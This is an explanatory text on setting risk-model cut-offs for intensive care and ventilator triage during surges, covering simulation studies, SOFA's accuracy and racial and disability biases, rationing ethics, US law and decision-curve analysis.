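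At the reported death rates of 99% without intensive care and 50.7% with it, each severe patient admitted to intensive care reduces expected deaths by 0.483. The best cut-off therefore got about 900 more severe patients into intensive care than the Youden cut-off did at a reproduction number of 4, about 400 more at 10, and roughly 100 more at 1.5. The cut-off matters most when there are too few beds for everyone flagged but enough for a large share of the truly severe patients.

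### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The 99% death rate outside intensive care is an assumption. Kim and colleagues took it from *The value of triage during periods of intense COVID-19 demand* (Wood, Pratt and colleagues, 2021), which based it on clinical guidance because there were no suitable data. That paper's death rates inside intensive care average 41%, which also differs noticeably from 50.7%.

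These rates affect the number of lives saved much more than they affect the cut-off. Changing them, like changing the cost ratio in a full hospital, leaves the aim the same, which is to get as many severe patients as possible into beds. If the death rate outside intensive care were 80%, the reduction in deaths at a reproduction number of 4 would shrink from 18% to about 13%, but the best cut-off would hardly move.

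The assumption that every non-severe patient survives is more problematic. In effect, the simulation uses the flow of patients to calculate the harm a false alarm does by taking a bed from someone else, and it counts no other harm. With unlimited beds, the best policy would therefore be to send everyone to intensive care. The assumption also overlooks patients who survived because they were treated early, which is a reason to set the cut-off lower.

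Length of stay probably matters most. The simulation used British data in which survivors stay about 19 days on average and patients who die stay about 12. Since non-severe patients always survive in the simulation, a patient admitted on a false alarm apparently occupies an intensive care bed for longer than a typical severe patient does. In a real hospital, staff would notice within days that such a patient was well enough to leave.

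In the worked cohort, with ten beds and ten-day stays for everybody, 48 severe patients got beds under the high cut-off and 36 under the middle one. If patients admitted on false alarms leave after three days instead, those numbers rise to 55 and 57. The middle cut-off would then be the better choice on the measure that Kim and colleagues used, which counts the lost bed as the only harm of a false alarm.

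The last main assumption is that patients above the cut-off are admitted in order of arrival. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.9 can be refused a bed because the unit is full of patients at 0.4, and ward patients are not reconsidered when a bed opens. Reassessing them would help, as would adjusting the cut-off to the number of free beds. Kim and colleagues used one cut-off throughout each surge and chose it knowing how that surge would unfold. A hospital in the third week of a surge does not know whether it needs a cut-off of 0.16 or 0.39.

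The comparison with the Youden index also makes the result look better than it is. Read as a probability, the Youden cut-off of 0.013 implies that a missed patient is about 76 times as bad as a false alarm, and few intensive care units short of beds would admit patients on that basis. For a well-calibrated model, the Youden cut-off should be near the prevalence of 4.8%. The much lower value suggests that the model underestimated risk in this range, or that 271 severe patients were too few to locate the cut-off precisely. Either way, another hospital should not copy 0.39 or 0.66 into its own model. Flagging the same share of patients would transfer better than using the same probability.

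Finally, some of the reported death rates are too low for the stated inputs. If 4.8% of patients are severe and 50.7% of those die even with a bed, at least 2.4% of all patients must die, yet the table gives 1.7% for the mildest surge. The calculation may have divided deaths by the whole population of 60,000 instead of by the number infected. An epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.5 infects about 58% of a population, so dividing by the number infected would give 2.9%, which is consistent with the inputs. This error would leave the percentage reductions unchanged, but it does not explain the rates below 2.4% in three of the four real waves. The direction of the results is believable because it follows from the logic of full beds, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy.

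### When everyone in the queue needs intensive care

Wood and colleagues found much smaller gains. They simulated a 20-bed unit with data from 9,505 COVID-19 admissions to British intensive care. Every simulated patient needed a bed, and age was the only basis for choosing among them because no other characteristic had good enough data. Patients under 40 had a 15% chance of dying in intensive care, compared with 60% for those in their seventies.

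They compared first-come admission with three rules. A strict cut-off refuses everyone above an age limit. A "tolerance" rule admits older patients if a certain number of beds are free, much like the reserve in the 15-bed example. An "interrupt" rule admits anyone while there is room but discharges an older patient when a younger one needs the bed. With a limit of 60 years and an epidemic slowed by lockdown, the average changes were:

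| Rule | Deaths after refusal | Deaths after early discharge | Deaths in intensive care | All deaths | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 303 | 0 | 100 | 403 | 10,033 |
| Strict cut-off | +65 | 0 | −50 | +15 | −555 |
| Tolerance, three free beds | +16 | 0 | −21 | −5 | −768 |
| Interrupt | −54 | +61 | −19 | −11 | −1,006 |

The strict cut-off increased deaths. Wood and colleagues attribute this partly to length of stay, since younger patients survive more often and survivors stay longer, so the unit can admit fewer patients. But in their inputs, patients under 60 stay only about 12% longer than older ones and gain about 56% more from a bed, so they still benefit more per day. The strict rule probably does more harm by excluding older patients even when beds are empty. The tolerance rule avoids much of this waste, and under it deaths fell slightly instead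 of rising.

Even the interrupt rule prevented only 2.7% of deaths. This may be an underestimate, because the simulation gave patients who left early a 99% chance of dying, even on the last day of a long stay. The reduction in life-years lost was larger, at 10%, because under the rule some older people die in place of younger ones. These figures do not settle whether a hospital may do that.

The gap between 2.7% and 18.1% comes mainly from differences in which patients were competing for beds. In the Korean simulation, a higher cut-off excluded patients who gained nothing from intensive care, which freed beds without harming them. In the British simulation, every patient refused a bed lost a real chance of survival. A hospital should expect a large benefit from keeping false alarms out of scarce beds, and a much smaller one from choosing among patients who all need them.

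*Improved performance of an intensive care unit* compared the periods before and after a hospital replaced first-come, first-served admission with a system of priorities. Patients in the second period were sicker, but hospital mortality was lower and stays tended to be shorter. Other things may have changed between the periods, so the new system may not explain all of the improvement.

### Keeping the full predicted risk

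Many systems reduce the predicted risk to a yes-or-no flag before anyone uses it. Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, studied what is lost by doing this when one worker has to get through a queue of cases and delay does more harm in the urgent ones. The worker learns whether a case is urgent only after starting it, and can then finish it or set it aside.

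A yes-or-no flag sorts the queue into two groups and leaves the order within each to chance. Calibrated probabilities also rank the cases within each group. Shen and colleagues proved that the more the probabilities vary within a group, the fewer urgent cases end up behind non-urgent ones. Ranking by risk had the same advantage over order of arrival when the cohort had 100 beds.

Their method also gives a threshold for setting a case aside. If it takes a fifth of the time to find out whether a case is urgent, and delay is ten times as costly for urgent cases, the threshold is a predicted risk of 28%. Above that, the worker should set aside any case that proves non-urgent, because the next one is likely to be urgent; otherwise it is better to finish the case.

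In a test with a simple sepsis model trained on 110,204 hospital admissions, the finer probabilities consistently led to lower delay costs than the two-group version. The test assumed one worker, cases that all took equally long and no deaths while waiting, so it is closer to a doctor reviewing a list than to a ward with beds. For reviewing a list, it makes sense to show staff the probability as well as the flag, which takes little effort.

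### Building a simulation for one hospital

A hospital that wants to set its own cut-off can follow the same steps as Kim and colleagues:

1. Generate daily arrivals for several surges, from mild to worse than anyone expects.
2. Decide at random whether each patient is severe, and draw a predicted risk from the model's outputs for real patients of that kind who were not in its training data.
3. Apply an admission rule, including what happens when the unit is full and whether ward patients can move up later.
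4. Draw a length of stay and an outcome, and free the bed when the stay ends.
5. Repeat with the same simulated patients for each cut-off, often enough that chance differences are smaller than the differences between cut-offs.

Kim and colleagues repeated each surge 20 times, while Wood and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions. The useful outputs are the three types of death, the number of severe patients without a bed, the number of patients turned away each day, and the number of days beds stood empty. A hospital could not tell from total deaths alone whether its cut-off was too high or too low. It may need to raise the cut-off if many patients die for lack of a bed while falsely flagged patients occupy the unit, or lower it if many unflagged patients die while beds are empty.

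Some inputs deserve more effort than others. A reasonable order for varying them is:

| Input | Reason for its place |
|---|---|
| Size and speed of the surge | It alone moved the Korean cut-off from 0.02 to 0.66 |
| Length of stay, with a separate figure for false alarms | It can reverse the choice between two cut-offs |
| Number of staffed beds | It determines how many beds to hold in reserve |
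| Accuracy and calibration of the predicted risks | Errors near the cut-off change who is flagged |
| Benefit of a bed | It changes the number of lives saved, but changes the cut-off mainly if some groups benefit more than others |

Length of stay should include the time patients spend waiting to leave. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes simulations in which a patient ready for transfer keeps the bed until the transfer is complete. Its simulations generate each patient's course with a model trained on patient records, instead of drawing a length of stay from a fixed distribution. This could be more realistic for a familiar disease, but early in an outbreak there would be few records to learn from.

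The benefit of an intensive care bed is the hardest input to measure, because doctors send the sickest patients there. To get around this, Kim, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *ICU Admission Control*, compared similar patients at 15 American hospitals who arrived when intensive care was busy or quiet, since a busy unit admits fewer people for reasons unrelated to their illness. They also allowed for crowding elsewhere in the hospital, which could harm patients directly. Admission reduced bad outcomes such as readmission by 30% to 75%, depending on the outcome.

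In a simulation of a 21-bed unit, a better admission rule was worth about five times as much as an extra bed, before counting the cost of running the bed. The benefit more than tripled with the addition of information that doctors could see but the records lacked. So a simulation based only on recorded data may favour a rule that performs worse than one that leaves doctors some discretion.

Before trusting the results, the hospital should run the simulation on a past surge and compare simulated with actual bed occupancy. Published studies often skip this step. An independent team re-ran Wood and colleagues' code, and its *Summary report* records that all five results it checked came out the same. But the team's *Reporting guidelines* assessment found no comparison with real events in the study. Without that comparison, the matching results confirm the computation but don't show whether the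 simulated unit behaves like a real hospital.

Past records need some cleaning first. *Simulating crisis triage*, a study of ventilator allocation in New York, treated gaps of one or two days in a patient's ventilator record as missing paperwork if they fitted set patterns, so that the simulation would not reallocate machines still in use. The study also fixed in advance when scarcity rules would begin (at 95% of the pre-pandemic number of ventilators) and end (after two consecutive days of surplus). A hospital needs similar triggers for changing its cut-off, or the cut-off will change with every admission.

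Nobody knows early on how large a surge will be, so the hospital should choose a rule that does reasonably well in all the simulated surges, even if it isn't the best in any of them. A short table of cut-offs by number of free beds is probably the most practical form, because the triage nurse can count free beds but can't observe the reproduction number.

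## Using predictions to decide who is refused intensive care

In the uses discussed so far, a high predicted risk helps a patient get a bed. Under a crisis rationing protocol, a high predicted risk of death lowers the patient's priority, so a false positive is a patient who is refused intensive care but would have survived with it.

American states call these protocols crisis standards of care. One of the best known is New York State's 2015 guideline, which Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) describe in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*. Staff give out ventilators in order of arrival until none are left, then sort patients by SOFA, which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24, with higher scores for worse function. Patients scoring below 8 have high priority. Those scoring 8 to 11 get a ventilator only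 if nobody with high priority is waiting, and those above 11 get none. Patients scoring 0 also get none, presumably because someone without organ failure doesn't need one. After 48 and 120 hours, staff score everyone again and can take a ventilator from a patient who isn't improving if someone with higher priority needs it.

Other protocols use different cutoffs. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares New York's tiers with a system from Pennsylvania and one from Maryland. The Pennsylvania system gives top priority to scores below 6, and the Maryland system to scores below 9. A patient scoring 8 would have top priority only under the Maryland system.

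When the number of ventilators is fixed, as with beds, each one given to a patient who dies anyway leaves a potential survivor without one.

### Why severity is a poor guide to benefit

Consider three patients and one ventilator, with these invented risks:

| Patient | Risk of death with a ventilator | Risk of death without one | Deaths prevented per 100 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well without a ventilator | 5% | 5% | 0 |
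| Saved by a ventilator | 40% | 95% | 55 |
| Dying either way | 95% | 98% | 3 |

Identifying the patients whom a ventilator would save requires comparing each patient's risk of death with and without one. Ranking patients by severity would waste ventilators on those who would die even with one, and ranking them by likely survival would waste ventilators on those who would survive without one.

Protocols avoid part of this problem by ranking only patients who already meet the usual criteria for life support. If all of them would die without a ventilator, the benefit of a ventilator equals the chance of surviving with one, so ranking by predicted survival is correct. The assumption is much less plausible for intensive care beds, because many patients refused intensive care would survive on a ward.

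To estimate how much a treatment helps, a hospital needs outcomes for similar patients with and without it, and the measurements that led doctors to treat some and not others. Ordinary records rarely provide this information, because treatment has already changed many of the outcomes. One way around the problem is to compare busy and quiet periods in intensive care, as Kim, Chan and colleagues did.

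Even a good estimate may not apply to another hospital. In *An explanatory mixed-methods study of "ICU net benefit"*, Anesi, Glassman and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of intensive care over ward care at 27 hospitals for patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure. They then interviewed 118 staff at four hospitals where the benefit was especially high or low. Where intensive care added little, the wards had particularly strong systems for spotting deterioration and sending a team to the bedside. The harm of refusing someone an intensive care bed therefore depends partly on the ward where they are treated instead.

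### How well SOFA predicted deaths

A European working group developed SOFA in 1994 to describe organ failure in patients with sepsis, not to predict who would die, as *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* points out. It nevertheless became the standard score for rationing care. A survey found 26 COVID-19 triage policies in American hospitals, 20 of which used SOFA, according to Healio's *SOFA score 'inadequate' for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021).

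The same article reports a test of SOFA by Raschke and colleagues on 675 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at 18 intensive care units in the American southwest. Nearly 60% died or went to hospice care. SOFA had an AUROC of 0.59, lower than the 0.66 for age alone. SOFA adds up points for failing organs, and it may have separated these patients poorly because nearly all of them had the same failing organ. About 84% had three or four points for their lungs, and large majorities had no more than one point for each of the other organs.

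*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reported even worse results in 7,660 patients at 22 Midwestern hospitals, 90% of them with COVID-19. In the validation hospitals, SOFA had an AUROC of 0.54, and New York's three score bands had 0.51, close to chance. Adding age to SOFA raised its AUROC to 0.62. Patients over 80 had lower average SOFA scores than patients under 40 (5.3 against 6.3), but 31% of their episodes of life support ended in death or hospice care, compared with 5% for the younger group.

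By contrast, *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.883 among 320 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia and severe breathing trouble at Henry Ford Hospital. Only 111 of them were intubated, so the group probably included many milder cases, which are easier to distinguish from patients who will die. Doctors rationing ventilators have to choose among patients who all need one, and the score may predict deaths less accurately in that group.

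The number of survivors whom staff would turn away matters more than the AUROC. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) compares two protocols using 40,439 pre-pandemic American admissions in which the patient was ventilated. New York's guideline put 8.9% in the lowest priority group, and 39% of those survived to leave hospital. A protocol by White and Lo, which adds points for long-term illness, put 4.3% in the lowest group, and 56% of those survived. Only 1.6% of admissions were in the lowest group under both.

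The result also depends on when staff take the measurements. Using the worst values from the first day instead of the first values changed the SOFA score of 60% of patients, and changed it by two points or more for 18.6%. Refusing New York's lowest group would have freed 10.5% of ventilator hours. A hospital only 5% short of ventilators could probably borrow enough machines to avoid refusing anybody.

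### Patients whose risk SOFA overstates

Miller and colleagues examined 111,885 intensive care admissions from 2014 and 2015. In Pennsylvania's top tier, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. Part of the gap comes from SOFA's kidney component, which uses creatinine, a blood marker that is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with the same kidney function. Hermsen and colleagues add that SOFA penalises long-standing kidney disease much as it does sudden kidney failure, and that long-standing disease is more common among Black patients.

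To count the people affected, Miller and colleagues raised the SOFA cut-offs for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to equalize the odds of death between Black and White patients who qualified for care. In a severe shortage, where only the top tier gets care, this adjustment would restore priority to 2,601 of 16,688 Black admissions, or 15.6%. In a mild shortage, it would restore priority to 379 of the 669 Black admissions that would otherwise be refused, or more than half.

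Those counts are probably too high. The method equalises average deaths among everyone who qualifies, but wrongful refusals depend on risk near the cut-off. In the tier just below the top, 10.9% of Black and 12.4% of White patients died. The rise in deaths from tier to tier suggests that this gap corresponds to less than one SOFA point. The bias is real, but a two-point correction would be too large for many patients.

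The evidence from COVID-19 is less consistent. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients at the Yale hospitals had higher odds than White patients of a SOFA score of 6 or more. But Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care through Simulation*, found no significant racial gap in age-adjusted survival among ventilated patients in Rochester, New York. In their simulations, every protocol except a lottery gave Black and Hispanic patients ventilators more often than White patients. They suspect this reflects how patients were distributed between the city's two hospital systems. A hospital therefore can't assume that a bias found nationally has the same size or direction among its own patients.

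### Decision trees for ventilators

Grand-Clément and colleagues tried to design a better rule that staff could still understand and the public could debate. They used the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who were on ventilators at hospitals in the Bronx from March to May 2020. Of these patients, 543 died. The hospitals used as many as 253 ventilators at once but never ran out, so the records show how each patient fared on a ventilator.

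The method is a Markov decision process, in which a patient moves between states of health with probabilities that depend on the current state and the decision made. A state includes the SOFA score and whether it has risen or fallen. A decision is made at intubation on whether to give the patient a ventilator, and again after 48 and 120 hours on whether the patient keeps it. The algorithm starts with the last decision and works backwards, fitting a small decision tree at each step.

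The method also needs a penalty for each outcome. The researchers set the penalty at 100 for a death and 1 for a survival, and raised both by 10% for each further period on the ventilator. If staff had refused the patient a ventilator, they lowered the penalty for a death and raised it for a survival. If nearly all patients who are refused a ventilator die, these penalties make refusing someone who would have survived on one about twice as bad, at the last reassessment, as ventilating someone who dies. The resulting trees changed little when the researchers varied the penalties widely.

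Under the simplest tree, patients with a SOFA score of 11 or more at intubation and 10 or more at reassessment are refused. New York's guideline is stricter at reassessment, because patients who score 8 or more and are not improving can lose the ventilator.

The researchers then simulated the spring surge with fewer ventilators. Nobody in the data had lost a ventilator early, so they had to assume what would happen. A refused patient died with probability p and otherwise had the outcome in the records. The hospital's clinicians thought 0.90 or 0.95 reasonable, and the main results use 0.99. With 180 ventilators, the average results were:

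| Rule | Deaths | Deaths caused by the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York guideline | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Decision tree using SOFA | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Best policy without the tree restriction | 568.5 | 25.5 |

New York's guideline saved two or three more lives than order of arrival. The tree saved about nine more than the guideline, and would have saved about six more still if the rule had not needed to be readable. The guideline and order of arrival also led to almost the same number of deaths at other capacities. The tree reduced deaths from the shortage by up to about a quarter, though the differences necessarily shrink as the number of ventilators approaches what patients need.

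Patients who would have died even with intensive care die whatever p is, so deaths from the shortage equal p times the number of potential survivors refused. Halving p therefore roughly halves the last column and leaves the rules in the same order. This holds only because p is the same for everyone. If patients with low scores could often manage on an oxygen mask, a rule that refused them would do less harm than the table suggests.

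More than 40% of the patients refused at intubation under New York's guideline would have survived with a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients, so choosing at random would have refused fewer people who would have survived. The rule for a score of 0 is a likely cause, since about a quarter of patients scored 1 or less at intubation and few scored above 11. After patients had been on a ventilator for 48 hours, every rule was better at identifying those who would die. This favours giving more people a trial of treatment and then reassessing them, although taking a ventilator away may distress staff more than never providing one.

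The tree's advantage is probably somewhat smaller than nine lives, because the researchers built and tested it on the same 807 patients. A tree that also used age did worse than the one using SOFA alone, refusing about 234 patients instead of 192. Grand-Clément and colleagues offer two explanations. The more convincing one is that dividing 807 patients into more groups made the estimates unreliable. The other is that age may predict COVID-19 deaths poorly, but survivors in their data were six years younger on average than those who died.

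### Ranking patients who have the same score

In *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined SOFA-2, an updated version of the SOFA score. They trained 20 neural networks to predict death or discharge to hospice from 43 routine measurements and averaged the predictions into an index. They developed the index on patients in Massachusetts, then tested it on other patients there and at health systems in Georgia and Pennsylvania.

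When two patients had the same SOFA-2 score and only one died, the index gave the one who died the higher risk 71% to 79% of the time. No existing tool did better than 65%. In Massachusetts, 17.2% of patients with a score of 3 in the index's highest-risk third died or went to hospice, compared with 8.5% of patients with a score of 11 in its lowest-risk third.

The researchers then simulated a rationing policy with four SOFA-2 bands: below 6, 6 to 8, 9 to 11, and 12 or more. Patients in the lowest band came first. If places ran out within a band, younger age groups had priority, and then a lottery decided. For comparison, they formed bands of the same size from a version of the index that did not use age, sex or weight. When about 80% of patients could receive critical care, the index excluded 15.5 fewer survivors per 1,000 patients than SOFA-2 did.

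This does not mean that 15.5 lives would be saved, because every patient in the data received intensive care and nobody knows how the excluded ones would have fared without it. A more accurate forecast of survival also gives priority to more patients who would recover without intensive care. If most of the survivors whom the index brought back in were such patients, few lives would be saved.

The index narrowed the overall gaps between groups. Per 1,000 patients in each group, SOFA-2 excluded 13.0 more Black than White survivors, and the index excluded 4.0 more. In Massachusetts, the estimated gap was wider with the index, but the difference could be due to chance. Decisions based on the index changed from one hour to the next for about 3% to 4% of patients, compared with 0.5% to 0.6% for SOFA-2. Averaging the index over three hours halved these changes. A hospital that used the index would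 need a rule for whether a refused patient could get a bed if the decision changed an hour later.

### When refusal confirms the forecast

All these studies could count wrongly refused patients only because nobody had actually refused them. Once a hospital starts rationing, that evidence disappears.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients an 80% risk of dying with a ventilator, when their true risk is 60%. Staff refuse all 100, and 98 die. The refusals caused 38 of those deaths. An analyst who compared the 98 deaths with the 80 predicted, ignoring the effect of the refusals, would conclude that the model underestimated risk and raise its predictions, so staff would refuse even more people. The analyst also couldn't tell from the records if the model overstated risk only for Black patients, since nearly all patients refused a ventilator die, whatever their risk would have been with one.

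A weaker form of this happens in ordinary times, when doctors stop treating patients they expect to die. In Wunsch and colleagues' data, 53% of the lowest priority group under New York's guideline were still receiving full treatment around the end of their intensive care stay, compared with 78% of the highest. Some of the patients who died might have lived if treatment had continued, so the guideline may wrongly refuse more than the 39% who survived.

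A hospital can limit the damage by marking every refusal in the records and never counting a death after refusal as evidence about treated patients. It can also draw lots among patients with nearly equal scores. On average, the winners and losers differ only in whether they get a ventilator, so the difference in their survival measures the ventilator's benefit. This would provide the data needed to rank patients by benefit, though only for those near the cut-off.

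### The price of a wrongful refusal

Much of the ethical disagreement is about how bad it is to refuse someone who would have lived, and whether it is equally bad whichever patient is refused. For example, the last ventilator might raise a 30-year-old's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and a 70-year-old's by 50. If they survive, the 30-year-old can expect to live another 50 years and the 70-year-old another 12.

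A policy that aims to save the most lives treats each life as equal, so every wrongful refusal counts as one death. It gives the ventilator to the 70-year-old, who gains more from it, and accepts some refusals to prevent a larger number of deaths. The strongest objection is that this policy depends on forecasts the available scores can't supply. Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that if a guideline does no better than order of arrival, there may be no ethical justification for taking a ventilator from a patient.

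If the aim is to save the most years of life, the 30-year-old gets the ventilator, because they can expect to gain 20 years and the 70-year-old 6. A related "fair innings" view supports the same choice because the younger patient has lived fewer years. The best objection is that counting years penalises people whose lives are shorter because of poverty or disability. Points for long-term illness have this effect in practice. In Miller and colleagues' data, the points lowered the priority of 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of White patients under the Pennsylvania system.

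Herington and colleagues tested whether the two aims conflict. They simulated one ventilator for every two patients, using 3,707 admissions, and assumed that everyone refused would die. Compared with a lottery, the other rules saved:

| Rule | Lives per 1,000 patients | Life-years per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest age band first | 28.7 | 3,408 |
| SOFA and long-term illness, then age | 18.0 | 1,454 |
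| Full SOFA score | 16.7 | 839 |
| SOFA and long-term illness (Colorado) | 14.7 | 999 |
| SOFA in three bands (New York) | 13.2 | 416 |

They conclude that there was no trade-off, since the rules that saved more lives generally saved more life-years. The age rule did best on both. However, the full SOFA score saved two more lives per 1,000 than Colorado's rule but 160 fewer life-years, so a committee choosing between those two would still have to decide whether lives or life-years matter more.

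A lottery gives both patients an equal chance and treats refusing either as equally bad, however much each would gain. It can't be biased by a faulty score, and it would save only about 13 fewer lives per 1,000 than SOFA scores grouped into New York's bands. The best argument against a lottery is that this gap grows as prediction improves. In Herington and colleagues' simulation, where staff in effect chose between two patients at a time, a perfect forecast would have saved about 99 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery. Few people would want staff to draw lots between a patient almost certain to recover and one almost certain to die.

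Protecting disabled patients means treating some refusals as unacceptable, however many lives or life-years they would save. Suppose the 30-year-old has a disability that reduces expected remaining life from 50 years to 14. The expected gain falls to 5.6 years, so a rule that maximises life-years now chooses the 70-year-old, even though the disability doesn't affect how well the ventilator works. SOFA can also count against disabled people because it includes a coma scale based partly on speech and movement, so a lifelong impairment can be scored as a sign of brain failure. The strongest counterargument is that some conditions do reduce the chance of surviving with a ventilator. If staff must ignore those too, more ventilators will go to people who die, and some of the people left without one will be disabled.

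The strongest case is for combining these positions according to how accurate the forecast is. Staff could refuse patients who would almost certainly die even with treatment, disregard how long patients might live after leaving hospital, and draw lots among those whom the score can't reliably separate. With an AUROC of 0.54, the lottery would include most patients.

### Legal limits in the United States

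Federal law forbids discrimination on grounds of disability and race in health care, and some protocols came into conflict with it early in the pandemic. According to Wunsch and colleagues, White and Lo revised their protocol in April 2020 after concerns that it violated antidiscrimination law, but the new version is hard to put into practice.

The Office for Civil Rights in the federal health department also issued guidance in 2020 against denying care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgements about a person's worth based on age or disability. Hermsen and colleagues report that many states then reduced the role of age in their protocols or removed it. The guidance was not binding, and no court has tested it. Forecasting short-term survival from a patient's own condition is probably legally safer than assigning points for expected lifespan.

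Age is the most disputed case. Hermsen and colleagues argue that the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 permits much wider use of age than the laws on race, sex and disability allow. Under the Act, a programme may use age to approximate something it needs to know but can't practically measure, and they hold that short-term survival qualifies. Their reading is plausible but not settled. They favour using age, and Herington and colleagues call the legal status of age-based rules uncertain.

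Leaving age out also harms young patients. In Hermsen and colleagues' validation hospitals, SOFA alone predicted that 13% of episodes among patients under 40 would end in death or hospice care, when only 5% did. A protocol that ignores age to avoid refusing older patients because of their age would therefore wrongly refuse more young ones.

Hermsen and colleagues consider it legally and politically impossible to include race in a rationing score. That would rule out separate cut-offs for Black patients, such as the two-point adjustment that Miller and colleagues used to measure the bias. A state can still correct the score for everyone, for example by changing the kidney component so that it no longer treats long-standing kidney disease as sudden kidney failure.

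## Testing a severity model against the chosen costs

After a hospital chooses a cost ratio, it still has to find out whether a given model is worth using at that ratio. Reports on severity models usually lead with accuracy or AUROC, which can't show this because they don't take the cost ratio into account.

### Why accuracy and AUROC are not enough

Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly. In the cohort of 1,000, it is 63.5% at the low cut-off, 85% at the middle one and 92.4% at the high one. Flagging nobody would give an accuracy of 90%, higher than at the middle cut-off, but would miss all 100 severe patients. Because misses and false alarms count equally in accuracy, the most accurate cut-off tends to flag very few people when severe illness is uncommon.

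Accuracy can even fall when predictions improve. Van Calster and colleagues corrected an ovarian cancer model that had predicted risks that were too low, which brought its predictions closer to what happened. But accuracy at a 10% cut-off fell because the higher predictions put more women above the cut-off, so the model found more cancers but also raised more false alarms.

Two tests can have the same AUROC but suit different hospitals. Suppose a hospital can buy one of two rapid blood tests that give only a positive or negative result. Test A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65, while test B has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.95. The AUROC of a yes-or-no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so both tests have an AUROC of 0.80. In the cohort, test A finds 30 more severe patients than test B and raises 270 more false alarms, or nine for each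 extra patient found. A hospital with a ratio of 30:1 should therefore buy test A, and one with a ratio of 4:1 should buy test B.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC value shows a model is useful, but they defend AUROC as a measure of ranking, even when severe cases are rare. Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve in that situation, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. This area ignores patients the model correctly leaves unflagged and changes with prevalence, so it measures ranking less well than AUROC. It also leaves out the costs of missed cases and false alarms.

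### Net benefit

As a reminder, net benefit combines the two errors and their relative cost in one number:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p/(1 − p)) ÷ patients assessed

Here p is the break-even probability, and p/(1 − p) equals 1 divided by the cost ratio. Rousson and Zumbrunn derive the formula from the gain from treating each patient who has the disease and the loss from treating each one who doesn't. They subtract the total loss from the total gain, then divide by the gain per patient, so that a user needs only the ratio between the two. For the cohort at 10:1, this gives:

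| Policy | Severe cases found | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 100 | 900 | 10.0 |
| Low cut-off | 95 | 360 | 59.0 |
| Middle cut-off | 85 | 135 | 71.5 |
| High cut-off | 60 | 36 | 56.4 |
| Perfect prediction | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The middle cut-off's score of 71.5 is equivalent to finding 71.5 severe patients with no false alarms. Each missed patient also lowers the score, because there is one fewer true positive.

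A hospital without a model could still flag everyone or no one, so the model's value is what it adds to the better of these two options. At 10:1, the better option is flagging everyone, and the middle cut-off adds 61.5. Multiplied by 10, this gain is equivalent to avoiding 615 false alarms per 1,000 patients without missing any more cases.

The same calculation for the ovarian cancer model gives a much smaller gain, although its AUROC of 0.91 is about the same as the cohort's. At a cut-off of 10%, or a ratio of 9:1, the model found 414 of 434 cancers among 894 women and raised 164 false alarms. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery, a gain equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women. Nearly half the women had cancer, so operating on all of them was already a good policy at that ratio.

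### How to read a decision curve

A committee doesn't have to agree on one ratio to use net benefit. A decision curve plots it for a whole range of break-even probabilities, with one line for the model and one for each of the two default policies. In numbers, the curve for the cohort looks like this, per 1,000 patients:

| Cost ratio | Break-even probability | Flag everyone | Low cut-off | Middle cut-off | High cut-off |
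|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 33.3% | −350 | −85 | 17.5 | 42 |
| 4:1 | 20% | −125 | 5 | 51.3 | 51 |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | 10 | 59 | 71.5 | 56.4 |
| 30:1 | 3.2% | 70 | 83 | 80.5 | 58.8 |
| 60:1 | 1.6% | 85 | 89 | 82.8 | 59.4 |
| 120:1 | 0.8% | 92.5 | 92 | 83.9 | 59.7 |

Flagging no one always has a net benefit of zero. The line for flagging everyone crosses zero where the break-even probability equals the prevalence, which is 10% here. If the model is well calibrated, its line follows whichever of the three cut-offs has the highest net benefit at each cost ratio.

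A reader of the curve first marks off the range of ratios that people could reasonably hold and ignores the rest. For the ovarian cancer model, clinicians from several countries gave cut-offs between 5% and 40%, or ratios from 19:1 down to 1.5:1. Within the chosen range, the policy with the highest line is best. If a committee were split between 4:1 and 30:1, the cohort's model would beat both defaults across that whole range, so the committee could adopt it before agreeing on a ratio.

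A tool with a fixed cut-off is useful over a narrower range. The middle cut-off beats both defaults only between about 1.6:1 and 51:1. Rousson and Zumbrunn show the same effect in data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model with six inputs beat both defaults for break-even probabilities from about 15% to 50%. When they fixed its cut-off at 31%, which gave the highest Youden index, its net benefit quickly fell below that of the defaults as the break-even probability moved away from 31%.

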